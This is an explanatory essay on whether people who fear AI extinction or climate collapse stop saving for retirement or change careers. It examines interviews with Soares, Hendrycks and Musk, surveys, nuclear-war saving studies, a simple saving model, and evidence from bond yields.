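Berg and Wiseman would rather parents stopped trying to justify having children. They expect children to ask why their parents didn't do more to "care for the only world they have to live in", rather than why their parents had them, though some might ask both. Cripps similarly thinks being a good parent now includes trying to do something about climate change. This makes the choice harder for people who forgo a family to have time for that work, because having a child would strengthen their duty to do it and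 leave them less time for it.

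## Who has stopped saving for retirement?

Most press coverage of people who have stopped saving for retirement because of AI is about two men, Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks. Several outlets misreported what Hendrycks said.

### The odds Soares gives

Soares, who left Google in 2014 to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in the summer of 2025 that he set nothing aside for his 401(k). "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). He also thought the industry was moving so fast that "we've run out of time" to develop adequate technical safeguards.

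In October 2026, The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, asked Soares on a podcast he hosts whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Soares said that was how it looked to him "at this point". According to Gioino, Soares added that he didn't think the catastrophe was inevitable and was doing everything he could to stop it.

The full headline of Wilkins (2026), *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, describes Soares as "so sure we're all going to die", but a probability somewhere above 50% is far from certainty. The confusion may come from his comparison with playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. Soares is sure that people would lose to a superintelligence built with today's methods, but he hopes governments will prevent anyone from building one.

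His current odds can't fully explain why he stopped saving, because he stopped around 2016 and may have had different odds in mind then. The decision has probably cost him money so far, since US share prices roughly tripled between 2016 and 2025. The idle Google account is weak evidence on its own, because employees who leave a company can't keep paying into its plan. His statement that he does not save for retirement is better evidence, though he may have savings for other purposes.

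### Hendrycks wanted money he could reach

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That year, when he was in his late twenties, he wasn't contributing to a 401(k) because he might need the money early, he said in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. He thought the long-term risk of catastrophe was "pretty substantial" and wanted savings he could use in an AI-enabled war or some other disaster. Americans who withdraw money from a 401(k) before age 59½ usually pay a 10% penalty as well as income tax.

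In 2025 he gave The Atlantic a different reason. He expected that by the time he could draw on a retirement account, in about the mid-2050s, the world would be one in which "everything is fully automated", adding "if we're around."

In *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, Tangermann wrongly reported on the technology site Futurism that Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by his retirement, and other websites repeated the claim. Hendrycks predicted full automation if humanity survives. He evidently thought it might not survive, but he did not predict extinction. Wong's article may have encouraged the mistake by introducing Hendrycks's remark as a "similar rationale" to Soares's.

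Neither interview shows that Hendrycks had stopped saving. In 2023 he was deciding where to keep his money, and wanting ready cash may be a weaker reason to avoid a pension than it seems, since a disaster bad enough to make a pension unreachable might well close the banks too. A reader of tobyj's *No one in my org puts money in their pension* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also explained that American retirement accounts are less locked up than people think. In a Roth 401(k), savers pay tax on the money when they put it in. If the employer allows it, they can move that money to an individual account and withdraw their contributions without paying tax again. Other exceptions cover hardship, and in an emergency savers can take the money out and pay the tax later. The accounts also offer better protection from creditors than ordinary savings.

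### Musk expects abundance

Elon Musk reached the same conclusion as Soares from the opposite forecast. On the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". Musk expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He thinks AI, robots and new energy technology would then produce enough for everyone to have whatever they wanted, regardless of their earnings or savings. He also warned that this might cause social unrest and leave people without a sense of purpose.

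He said saving would be irrelevant if "any of the things that we said are true", according to HousingWire. But one of those things could come true without making saving irrelevant. He predicted that within five years everyone would have better medical care than anybody has today. If that happened without the universal riches he also predicted, people would live longer and need larger pensions.

Allison Schrager, a Bloomberg columnist, made much the same point in a reply that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. She is optimistic about AI and has money in an index fund. But she thinks people should save in every scenario that is at all likely:

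- AI may resemble railways or electricity, which transformed life without a sudden jump in growth. Investments would do well, but not well enough to make up for how little Americans save.
- AI may be far more powerful and cure cancer. Retirements would then last longer, and human carers would probably cost more, because people would still want human company.
- AI may disappoint investors. Share prices would fall for years, and the government would collect less tax to pay for benefits.

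Schrager grants that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but thinks this is too unlikely to guide anyone's retirement plans. Soares could accept nearly all of her reasoning. They disagree about the chance of extinction, and she doesn't argue for her view of it in her column.

Her reply is less convincing against Musk's own scenario, because she assumes that people will still have to pay other people for care. A better objection is that abundance wouldn't guarantee everyone a share. In Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, the innovation theorist John Nosta called a universal income "a coordination problem at the scale of civilization". If machines did all the work and governments failed to share out the proceeds, people without savings would suffer most, a risk that Musk, the richest person in the world, doesn't face.

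An empty pension account is therefore weak evidence of what its owner expects. Soares expects to be dead, Musk thinks everyone will be rich, and Hendrycks wanted cash for an emergency. Anyone surveying people about whether they have stopped saving because of AI would also have to ask why.

### Among people who fear AI

Marketplace found one family who weren't saving for college because they expected AI to become smarter than most humans. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife, Sharon, had two children aged eight and six. Sharon said people looked at them "like we're crazy". They spent some of the money they would have saved on a very expensive extra holiday. The Korineks were betting that college would lose its value, which could happen without AI killing anyone. Everyone Marketplace interviewed who expected an AI revolution admitted they might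 be wrong.

At a party in London in the summer of 2022, an AI alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. In a post about a year and a half later, tobyj retold this from memory, which he warned was only "so so". The post's title suggests that the whole organisation had given up on pensions, which goes further than the story does. Taking the minimum is also not much of a sacrifice, since British employers have to enrol most of their staff in a pension and many employees who have never worried about AI pay in no more than the default.

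After the conversation, tobyj spent a few weeks wondering whether to put less into his own pension. At least two readers replied that they still paid into theirs. Another, who seems to be Australian, came to regret every contribution after Google and OpenAI announced impressive new models in the same week. That person's best guess about when advanced AI would arrive had hardly moved, but a long wait now seemed much less likely to them. A pension matters most if AI takes a long time to arrive, so this is a better reason to doubt one than a change in the best guess would be.

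On 18 November 2026, after AI timelines had become much shorter, Annapurna asked LessWrong users whether any of them had stopped saving, cut their working hours or started on a bucket list before superintelligence arrived. Neither of the first two people to reply had. The first was being more careful with money, to "weather the worst of it" if life became strange. They remembered the 1999 panic about the Y2K computer bug and thought programmers had prevented a real disaster, as AI researchers might now. The second saw no sense in rushing through a bucket list unless superintelligence would take those opportunities away.

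Two replies are too few to show what LessWrong's readers do with their money, but they do show that fear of AI can lead people to save as much as before, or more. *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reports that many people with short timelines advise saving nothing, some advise saving more than normal, and most savers haven't thought about AI at all.

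### Losing a job or losing the world

Surveys of the general public find a lot of worry about AI and retirement, most of it about work. In a survey by TIAA, a large American pension provider, 51% of Gen Z said AI was threatening their ability to save for retirement, 11 percentage points above the national average. When TIAA asked whether AI might disrupt their careers or reduce their earnings, 42% of Gen Z were very or extremely concerned, compared with 28% of Generation X and baby boomers. Fore (2026) reports these figures in *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most*.

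These young people still see a point in saving, but they fear that AI will leave them unable to do it. 59% of Gen Z feared they would spend their retirement savings too quickly and outlive them, and nearly half said ordinary retirement planning didn't allow enough for longer lives. People with those worries expect to grow old. Soares himself distinguished his view from fears about jobs when he told Thompson that he was "not really an AI job apocalypse guy".

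TIAA's chief executive told young people to start saving early. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but the advice is sound if unemployment is the main danger.

Musk's podcast prompted Business Insider to ask its newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. Of the about 200 who answered, 94% said they would stick to their savings plans, and 6% were willing to let AI take care of the future. People who read a business newsletter and answer its polls are probably keener on saving than most. The question was also about trusting AI to make everyone rich, so readers who expected AI to kill everyone had no good answer to choose.

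### Climate change and tight budgets

Young people also gave the state of the world as a reason for not saving well before most of them had heard of AI risk. In 2018 the American website Salon interviewed left-wing millennials who had no retirement savings and doubted that capitalism would last long enough for them to need any. One expected wars over resources. In 2022 The New York Times spoke to young Americans who had decided to enjoy their money now. Their reasons included climate change, the pandemic and the cost of living.

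These interviewees are the closest climate counterparts to Soares, but their accounts are weak evidence that climate change itself stopped anyone from saving. Capitalism could end without civilisation collapsing, and someone who mentions a pandemic, high rents and the climate might have stopped saving because of the rent alone.

The investment company Fidelity reported in 2022 that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving until things returned to normal. This is weak evidence that climate doom beliefs stop people from saving, because the answer doesn't mention climate change and suggests that many of them expected normal life to return.

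Low income makes this evidence even harder to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough saved to cover three months of expenses, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings. Many people in that position don't contribute to a pension, whatever they think about the future. Young adults are more likely to be both short of money and anxious about the climate, so climate worry and low saving would be correlated even if the worry had no effect on saving. People who can't afford a pension may also say they aren't saving because the world is ending, since that can be less painful than saying they are broke.

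To find out whether worry about the climate affects saving, researchers would have to compare people with similar incomes, debts and access to a workplace pension, and track their saving as their worries changed. Soares is a clearer case because, as a former Google engineer, he could presumably have afforded to save.

Climate activists have mostly tried to change what pension funds invest in. The British campaign Make My Money Matter, which the film director Richard Curtis co-founded in 2020, urged savers to press their pension funds to stop financing fossil fuels, advice that is useful only to people who keep paying into a pension.

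### Fear of nuclear war

The best evidence that fear of catastrophe changes saving comes from the Cold War. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) argued that when the threat is greater, people expect a shorter future and become less willing to give up spending today. He added measures of how threatened people felt to a standard statistical model of postwar US saving. One was the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets closer to midnight when it judges the danger greater. Saving tended to be lower when the threat seemed higher.

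This kind of study can't easily isolate the effect of nuclear fears on saving. It follows only the United States, where inflation, taxes and pensions were changing at the same time as relations with the Soviet Union. The experts who set the clock may also have been more or less frightened than ordinary savers.

In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) compared nineteen rich countries between 1981 and 1984. The net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where 10% more of the population thought a world war was likely, after he adjusted for other influences on saving.

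A 4.1-point drop in the national saving rate is too large to be simply the effect of frightened people saving less. Suppose everyone has the same income and saves 10% of it, and another tenth of the population comes to expect a war. If all of them stopped saving, the national rate would fall by only one point, to 9%. For it to fall by 4.1 points, each of them would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, which means spending 31% more than they earned.

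The share of people expecting war may reflect a wider pessimism that also affected saving among people who didn't expect war. But with only nineteen countries, some other national difference could easily explain much of the pattern. The 4.1 points are not a sound basis for predicting how fear of AI might affect saving.

In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), Russett and Slemrod had better evidence because they looked at individuals, using telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990, soon after the fall of the Berlin Wall. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, as opposed to running down their savings. They also tended to report less favourable changes in their saving and to plan to save less relative to what they already saved. The link remained after Russett and Slemrod adjusted for many demographic,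 economic and psychological characteristics, which partly addresses the problem that makes the climate interviews hard to interpret.

The respondents described their own saving over the telephone, and the study compared frightened people with calmer ones instead of following the same people as their fear rose or fell. Other factors could therefore also explain the results. Someone who was bad at planning might have saved little and also felt that the future was out of their hands. A recession began in the United States in July 1990 and Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, so money worries and fear of war may have grown together between the two surveys.

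The 1990s also give reason for caution about the idea that fear of nuclear war reduces saving. That fear faded during the decade, but American households went from saving roughly 8% of their disposable income in 1990 to about 5% in 2000, probably in part because rising share prices made them feel richer. Less fear could still have encouraged some saving, but other influences were clearly stronger.

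### Expecting to die young

A person can also expect a short life without expecting the world to end. In *YOLO* (2019), Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle surveyed Americans about their chances of survival. Young people underestimated their chances, while old people overestimated them. In a standard economic model of lifetime saving, young people with these beliefs saved 26% less than they would have if they had known the true odds.

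The 26% is the model's prediction, not a measurement of what young people failed to save. The survey responses were consistent with it. People with more distorted beliefs about survival also had different saving habits, even after adjusting for income, attitudes to risk and other characteristics. The distortion came partly from giving too much weight to rare events. If vivid news about AI or the climate has a similar effect, it could reduce saving even among people who wouldn't say they expect doom.

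Someone who expects to die early may still save for a partner or children who will outlive them. Extinction would remove that reason too, so a risk of extinction should reduce saving by more than an equal risk of dying individually.

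## How much should a belief in doom reduce saving?

In the standard economic model of saving, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that money will be useless in thirty years should cut their saving by about a quarter. This is a smaller cut than the half they might expect.

### A model with two periods

Suppose a person earns all their income now and will live entirely on savings in thirty years' time. Every dollar they save is a dollar less to spend today, and it grows to *R* dollars by the time they need it. They are saving the right amount when moving one more dollar in either direction would gain them nothing, which means that

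value of an extra dollar spent now = *β* × *p* × *R* × value of an extra dollar spent later.

Here *β* measures patience, the weight the person gives to later enjoyment compared with enjoyment today, and *p* is the chance that the money will matter later. A higher p(doom) means a lower *p*, so someone who is 90% sure of extinction within the thirty years has a *p* of at most 10%.

An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and economists describe how much less with a number called risk aversion, *γ*. If *γ* is 2, someone who spends twice as much values an extra dollar a quarter as much. The condition above then becomes

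later spending / present spending = (*βpR*)^(1/*γ*).

At a return of 4% a year after inflation, *R* is 1.04^30, or about 3.24. If the person cares 2% less about enjoyment for each year they have to wait, *β* is 0.98^30, or about 0.55. With no fear of doom and *γ* = 2, later spending should be 1.33 times present spending. A person who saves a share *s* of their income spends 1 − *s* now and 3.24*s* later, so *s* comes to 1.33 / (3.24 + 1.33), or 29%. Other odds give these results:

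| Chance that the money will matter | Share of income saved, *γ* = 2 | Share of income saved, *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 35% |
| 50% | 22% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% | 5% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.5% |

When *γ* is 2, saving falls much more slowly than the chance that the money will matter. Somebody with almost no savings would be destitute if the world survived, so the first few dollars they save are worth a great deal even if they will probably never need them. They would save less than 1% of their income only if they put the chance that the money will matter below about 1 in 1,600.

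A 10% risk hardly changes how much the person would save. If all the danger came before 2030, they would save 28% instead of 29%, so the answer to The Irish Times' headline question, whether to invest in a pension, is yes.

The last column uses *γ* = 1, which economists call log utility. The return on savings doesn't affect the result here, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means that a person needs to save less, and the two effects cancel. Saving falls almost in proportion to the probability of a normal future. Some people with short timelines use a similar rule of thumb, saving half as much if they see a 50% chance of a normal future and a tenth as much if they see a 10% chance. This rule works fairly well for *γ* = 1, but for *γ* = 2 it would leave someone who sees a 10% chance with only a quarter of the savings they ought to have.

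Nobody knows the right value of *γ*, and it probably differs between people. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) faces the same difficulty in assessing how much extinction risk humanity should accept in return for faster growth, and reports results that are "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion. In both models, *γ* also measures both how much people dislike gambles and how much they dislike uneven spending over their lives, although a real person may feel strongly about only one of these.

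### What a state pension changes

Most people will have some income in old age even if they save nothing. Social Security, the American state pension, replaces roughly 40% of an average earner's income. With that pension, the person in the model saves 20% of their income if they have no fear of doom, and should save nothing only if the chance that the money will matter is below 9%. That threshold is much higher than 1 in 1,600, but a person would still have to be more than 90% sure that their savings will be useless.

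This makes Nate Soares's decision to stop saving look more reasonable than the first table suggests. A 50% risk over ten years, at a constant hazard rate, leaves a 12.5% chance of surviving thirty years. With *γ* = 2 and Social Security worth 40% of income, a person facing those odds should save about 2%. Social Security replaces a smaller share of income for high earners, and if it replaced only a quarter, they should save about 6%.

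The answer changes if the danger is concentrated in the next few years. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction around the arrival of superhuman AI, but thinks survivors would be safe afterwards, has a *p* of 50%. Even with Social Security replacing a quarter of their income, they should save about 17%. To justify saving nothing, they would have to explain why the danger would continue for decades or why survivors wouldn't need the money.

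### Four futures

If AI makes everyone rich, as Elon Musk expects, an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing, so for a saver abundance lowers *p* just as extinction does. Savings would keep their usual value in an ordinary future, and would be worth more if AI took most of the jobs without making everyone rich.

To see how much more, suppose that a person who loses their job for good has to make their savings last twice as long. They can spend only half as much each year, so with *γ* = 2 an extra dollar is worth four times as much to them as in an ordinary retirement. Here is an example with invented odds:

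| Future | Chance | Value of a saved dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary life | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Job loss without abundance | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |

The last column adds up to 1, and this sum replaces *p* in the model. This person thinks there is a 60% chance that their savings will be useless, yet they should still save 29%, the same as someone with no worries about AI. If they expected ordinary life in place of the job losses, they should save only 21%. With *γ* = 1, a dollar is worth only twice as much after job loss, and they should save 25%, compared with 35% for someone with no worries.

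Schrager (2026), in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, goes through the possible futures but leaves out mass unemployment, which is the best reason for someone who takes AI seriously to keep saving. Anyone who says they don't save "because of AI" is therefore assuming that extinction and abundance are both much more likely than a bad job market.

### Saving to stay out of the underclass

Many people online worry about a "permanent underclass". Today someone with no savings can get a job and work their way up. If AI did all the work, people without savings would have nothing to sell, and whoever owned the machines would stay ahead for good. On this view the next few years are the last chance to build wealth, and people who expect such AI soon should save more than everyone else.

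Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, turned this worry into an economic model. When transformative AI arrives, AI workers replace all the human ones and households divide up their earnings according to how rich they already are. Each household's share is proportional to

(its wealth / average wealth)^*λ*.

If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each person an AI worker to replace their lost wages. If *λ* is 1, a household that is 10% richer on the day gets 10% more.

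Every household then has a reason to save to get ahead of the others. But because they all do this, nobody gets ahead, and they have all cut their spending for no benefit. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. With *λ* = 1, households initially save about 80% of everything the economy produces. With *λ* = 0, they initially spend more than they earn because they expect to be much richer soon.

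Maresca admits that the 80% figure is extreme, and it is not a sound basis for anyone's planning. The model assumes that growth jumps to 30% a year once transformative AI arrives, and it leaves out extinction. Despite these objections, the same forecast of early AI can lead to very high saving or to none, depending on how people expect society to share the proceeds.

The argument is also weaker for people with little money. Maresca thinks *λ* may well be much higher than 1, because control of AI could end up with the very richest. A household with a tenth of the average wealth would get a tenth of the average share if *λ* were 1, but at most a ten-thousandth if it were 4. Such a household would gain little from saving an extra $5,000 a year, and would do better to vote for a government that would share out the proceeds from AI.

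The choice of assets matters too, because in Maresca's model only capital gives a household a claim on AI earnings, and bonds give none. That suggests holding shares, ideally in companies that would profit if AI replaced the saver's job. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, models investors who buy AI shares as this kind of insurance. But the shares become expensive if enough people buy them for protection, and an ordinary saver who puts everything into them could lose a lot if AI disappoints.

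### Climate change and saving

Most people who fear climate change can still expect to grow old, so their fear rarely justifies saving nothing. Climate change is more likely to reduce what their investments earn and increase what they need in old age.

Lower returns make saving less rewarding, but they also leave the saver poorer later on, which is a reason to save more. With *γ* = 2, the second effect is larger. If damage from warming cut the annual return from 4% to 3%, the person in the model, without a state pension, would raise their saving from 29% of income to 32%. If they also expected later costs equal to a tenth of their present income, perhaps for insurance, cooling or moving away from a flood plain, they would save 35%. With *γ* = 1, the lower return would not change how much they save, but the extra costs would still be a reason to save more.

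A person who expects civilisation to collapse within thirty years has a better case for avoiding pensions. But people can survive a collapse, and survivors would still need food and shelter. So the forecast supports holding wealth in another form, such as a house on high ground with some land, rather than spending it. Soares's reason for not saving applies only to someone who expects to die in the collapse.

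### Employer contributions, penalties and Roth accounts

Many American employers match part of what their staff put into a 401(k), for example by adding 50 cents for each dollar, up to 6% of pay. The match makes the account worthwhile even for people who expect to empty it early. Suppose a worker who pays 22% income tax puts in $1,000 and the employer adds $500. If the worker later leaves the job and withdraws everything before age 59½, they lose 22% to tax and 10% to the early-withdrawal penalty, and keep $1,020 before any growth. They would have kept $780 if they had taken the $1,000 as pay, or $680 if they had put it in the account without a match.

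Someone who expects the world to end in 2029 may not get to spend much of an employer's retirement match before then. Some employers take back part of the match from people who leave within a few years, and staff usually can't withdraw money freely while they still work there.

A Roth IRA, the kind of Roth account people open for themselves, suits short timelines better because they can withdraw their contributions (though not the growth) at any age without further tax or penalty. People who use one instead of an ordinary investment account give up little flexibility and could save a lot of tax if they live to be old. The 2027 contribution limit is $7,500 for people under 50, and people with high incomes can't contribute directly.

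British pensions are much harder to withdraw from early. Savers generally can't take money out before age 55 (57 from April 2028), and most earlier withdrawals incur heavy tax charges. A British worker who expects catastrophe within ten years therefore has a better reason than an American to pay in only enough to get the full employer contribution and keep any other savings somewhere accessible.

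### Being wrong at 65

A person who saves $10,000 a year from 30 to 65, at 4% after inflation, ends up with about $737,000. If they save nothing for the first ten years because they expect doom, they end up with about $416,000. To catch up from age 40, they would have to save $17,700 a year, which is hard but possible for a well-paid engineer.

Someone who starts at 50 would need to save about $36,800 a year. In 2027, workers under 50 can put up to $25,500 into a 401(k), and most of those over 50 can put in $34,000, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Raises 401(k) Contribution Limit to $25,500 for 2027* (2026). So someone starting at 50 could not catch up through their own 401(k) contributions alone. Setting a date to reconsider the decision not to save, such as a fortieth birthday, would prevent most of the damage.

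Ignoring a real risk of doom usually does less harm than saving too little because of a false one. In the original model with *γ* = 2 and no state pension, saving as if there were a 90% chance of doom when there is none reduces expected welfare by as much as a 23% cut in lifetime income would. Ignoring a real 90% chance does as much harm as a 13% cut, and ignoring a real 50% chance does only as much as a 2% cut. People who are unsure of their own forecasts therefore have a reason to save somewhat more than those forecasts would justify.

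### What interest rates say about investors' beliefs

If millions of people expected doom and saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this reasoning to study what investors expect from AI. They argued that expecting either extinction or an economic boom would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people would save less if they expected to die soon or to be rich anyway.

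The two-period model can show roughly how large the rise should be. A whole country can't decide to consume more than it produces, so interest rates have to adjust until people are content with the growth the economy delivers. Solving the earlier equation for the yearly return gives approximately

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × growth + hazard rate of extinction.

With impatience of 2%, growth of 1% and *γ* = 2, the rate is 4%. If everyone expected a 50% chance of extinction over ten years, it would rise to about 11%. If they instead expected growth of 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define successful transformative AI, the rate would exceed 60%.

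Actual rates are far below that. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield directly measures the real interest rate. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Even if investors demanded that entire yield to cover the risk of extinction, and none of it for impatience or growth, it would imply only a 25% chance of extinction within ten years.

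In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from the then-low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen a lot since then. The thirty-year real yield reached a low of −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026), and an August 2026 auction produced a yield of 2.973%, the highest since the Treasury resumed selling thirty-year inflation-protected bonds in 2010. TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes this year's rise mostly to an inflation shock, and the 2021 low came during a pandemic, so it would be a mistake to credit AI with the increase.

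A 10% risk of extinction per decade, which is roughly what Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has in mind, would add only about one percentage point to interest rates, and they have moved by more than three points in five years for other reasons. So interest rates are good evidence that most investors don't share Soares's odds, but we can't tell from them whether most investors share Hubinger's.

### When a new model comes out

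In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2026) tried to separate AI's effect on interest rates from everything else that moves them. They looked at what happened around thirty dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released new models. If Chow and colleagues are right, impressive models should push long-term yields up.

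Yields fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters started expecting general AI sooner around the time of seventeen releases, and the fall in yields was concentrated around those seventeen. The result held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single release and when they adjusted for economic news, though it was less certain over six weeks than over three.

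Taken literally, the simplest model implies that the average release lowered either investors' expectations of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over thirty releases, the drop in the estimated chance adds up to 2.93 points. For that to be possible, the estimate must have started at 2.93% a year or higher, which is at least about 26% per decade. It is hard to believe that bond traders thought an extreme outcome was that likely in November 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out.

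Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changing fears of extinction could be the whole explanation. Ordinary government bonds and inflation-protected ones would both be worthless if everyone were dead. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged, but the ratio for long-term bonds did change.

Maresca has since offered another explanation, close to the underclass argument. In Maresca's newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. AI enriches people who own risky assets such as shares. People who buy safe bonds may instead expect to lose their wages, so they save more and accept a lower return. In Maresca's 2025 model, people also saved because they feared being left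 behind, but it predicted that rates would rise, with one-year rates of 10% to 16%.

Yields may have fallen for other reasons. AI could make rich people richer, and they save more of what they have. Faster growth could also make government debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default did not clearly change after the releases. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This suggests that investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is.

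Even the link between growth and interest rates is open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI mostly brought new kinds of goods rather than more of the old ones, people might save to afford them. For example, someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a strong reason to save for it.

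Prices may also fail to reflect what believers think. A person who expects extinction can make little money from being right, since nobody will be around to pay, and ordinary people can't borrow enough to move the market for American government debt. The releases Andrews and Farboodi studied also all came before the warnings of September 2026. The thirty-year yield, before adjusting for inflation, reached its highest level in a year on 5 October, four weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned, but had dropped by 0.37 percentage points by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). In the meantime, forecasters had again moved their dates for advanced AI earlier.

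## How have doom beliefs changed careers and studies?

Belief in a coming climate or AI catastrophe has led some people to leave ordinary jobs to help prevent it or prepare for it. It has led others to abandon long training because they doubt they will have time to benefit from it, and a few to give up their ambitions altogether.

People can take up work on climate or AI risk without believing in doom. The decision to abandon a degree depends less on how likely they think disaster is than on how soon they expect it or some other great change. Withdrawing makes sense only to someone who thinks further effort is useless or who cares more about something else.

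### Leaving work because of the climate

In July 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria, published *Deep Adaptation*, a paper in which he told readers to prepare for their societies to break down because of climate change. Critics thought he had gone well beyond the science, but people downloaded the paper more than a million times. Its followers expect most societies to collapse in the coming decades.

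Bendell kept his university post for five years after the paper, which he recalled in *A Year of Deep Adaptation* that one journalist had called a "career suicide note". He then took early retirement with the title of emeritus professor. He now helps run an organic farm school in Indonesia, makes music, writes about collapse and teaches a course on it a few times a year. In *Goodbye Academia* (2024), he says that writing the paper was partly why he left. But he was also unhappy that his university had to sell courses to people who wanted careers in large corporations, and this could have made him leave even if he had expected civilisation to survive.

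Bendell names three other academics, Rupert Read, Alison Green and Larch Maxey, among those who quit or cut their hours because of climate change. Andrew Medhurst left a job in the City of London for the climate cause and became finance director of Extinction Rebellion, where he could use his old skills.

Nobody appears to have counted how many readers did the same. According to the preface to the paper's 2020 edition, the paper influenced "hundreds of thousands of people" to reconsider their lives and work. That is close to the number of downloads at the time, and many people who download a paper never finish it. Bendell set up a forum for readers wondering what collapse meant for their jobs, including whether to quit. He has since written *Keeping your job at the end of the world* for people who stay in work that feels like a distraction, and he accepts that money and family limit who can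 leave.

France has a similar movement. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens coined the word *collapsologie* in a 2015 book on how industrial civilisation could collapse. Servigne had already left university research. French newspapers have profiled readers of the book who gave up city jobs for smallholdings, but these profiles don't show how common such moves are.

Complete withdrawal is harder to find. Hazlitt's *The Hideaway* describes Ben, who had worried about climate change for most of his adult life and came to believe that collapse was inevitable. He built a combined farm and bunker called the Barracks on thirteen acres, where he lived with a few rescued pigs. Even he had given up only on saving society, and still put a lot of work into the bunker so that he could outlive it.

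Most people who believe the world will end in their lifetime keep working. The climate magazine Grist cites a recent study in which one in three Americans held this belief, and employers would have noticed if even a tenth of them had quit their jobs because of it.

### School strikers and "climate quitters"

Greta Thunberg asked in 2018 why she should study for "a future that soon will be no more", in protest that nobody was trying to save that future. She took a year off school, went back in 2020 and graduated in 2023. Most of the pupils who joined her strikes missed some Friday lessons but stayed enrolled.

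Carla Hinrichs interrupted her law degree shortly before the state exam to work full time for Last Generation, a German climate group that blocked roads. Its name refers to the last generation able to prevent climate breakdown, so members had reason to think the protests couldn't wait until after an exam. But the name also implies that success is still possible, and someone sure of collapse would have had less reason to block a road.

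Ethical objections explain some career changes better than doom beliefs do. At a graduation ceremony in 2022, eight students of AgroParisTech, an elite French agricultural college, urged their classmates to "desert" the jobs they had trained for. They said that industrial farming was destroying nature and harming small farmers. A person can refuse to take part in that without expecting civilisation to fall. The eight gave up these careers only after completing their degrees.

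Most of what newspapers call "climate quitting" is weak evidence of doom beliefs. In 2023 the accounting firm KPMG reported that about one in five of the roughly 6,000 British office workers, students and apprentices it surveyed had turned down a job because the employer's environmental, social and governance record didn't match their values. That record covers much more than climate, including how a company treats its staff. Turning down an offer is also much easier than resigning, especially for someone with another offer.

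### Students who left to work on AI

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and later left. She told Forbes in August 2025 that she had been "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. Landymore's article *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* made her sound more certain than she was, though she did say that the way companies were developing AGI would lead to human extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios". She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT.

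Forbes also reported that Adam Kaufman had left Harvard to work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might deceive people. His brother, roommate and girlfriend had also taken leave from Harvard and were working at OpenAI.

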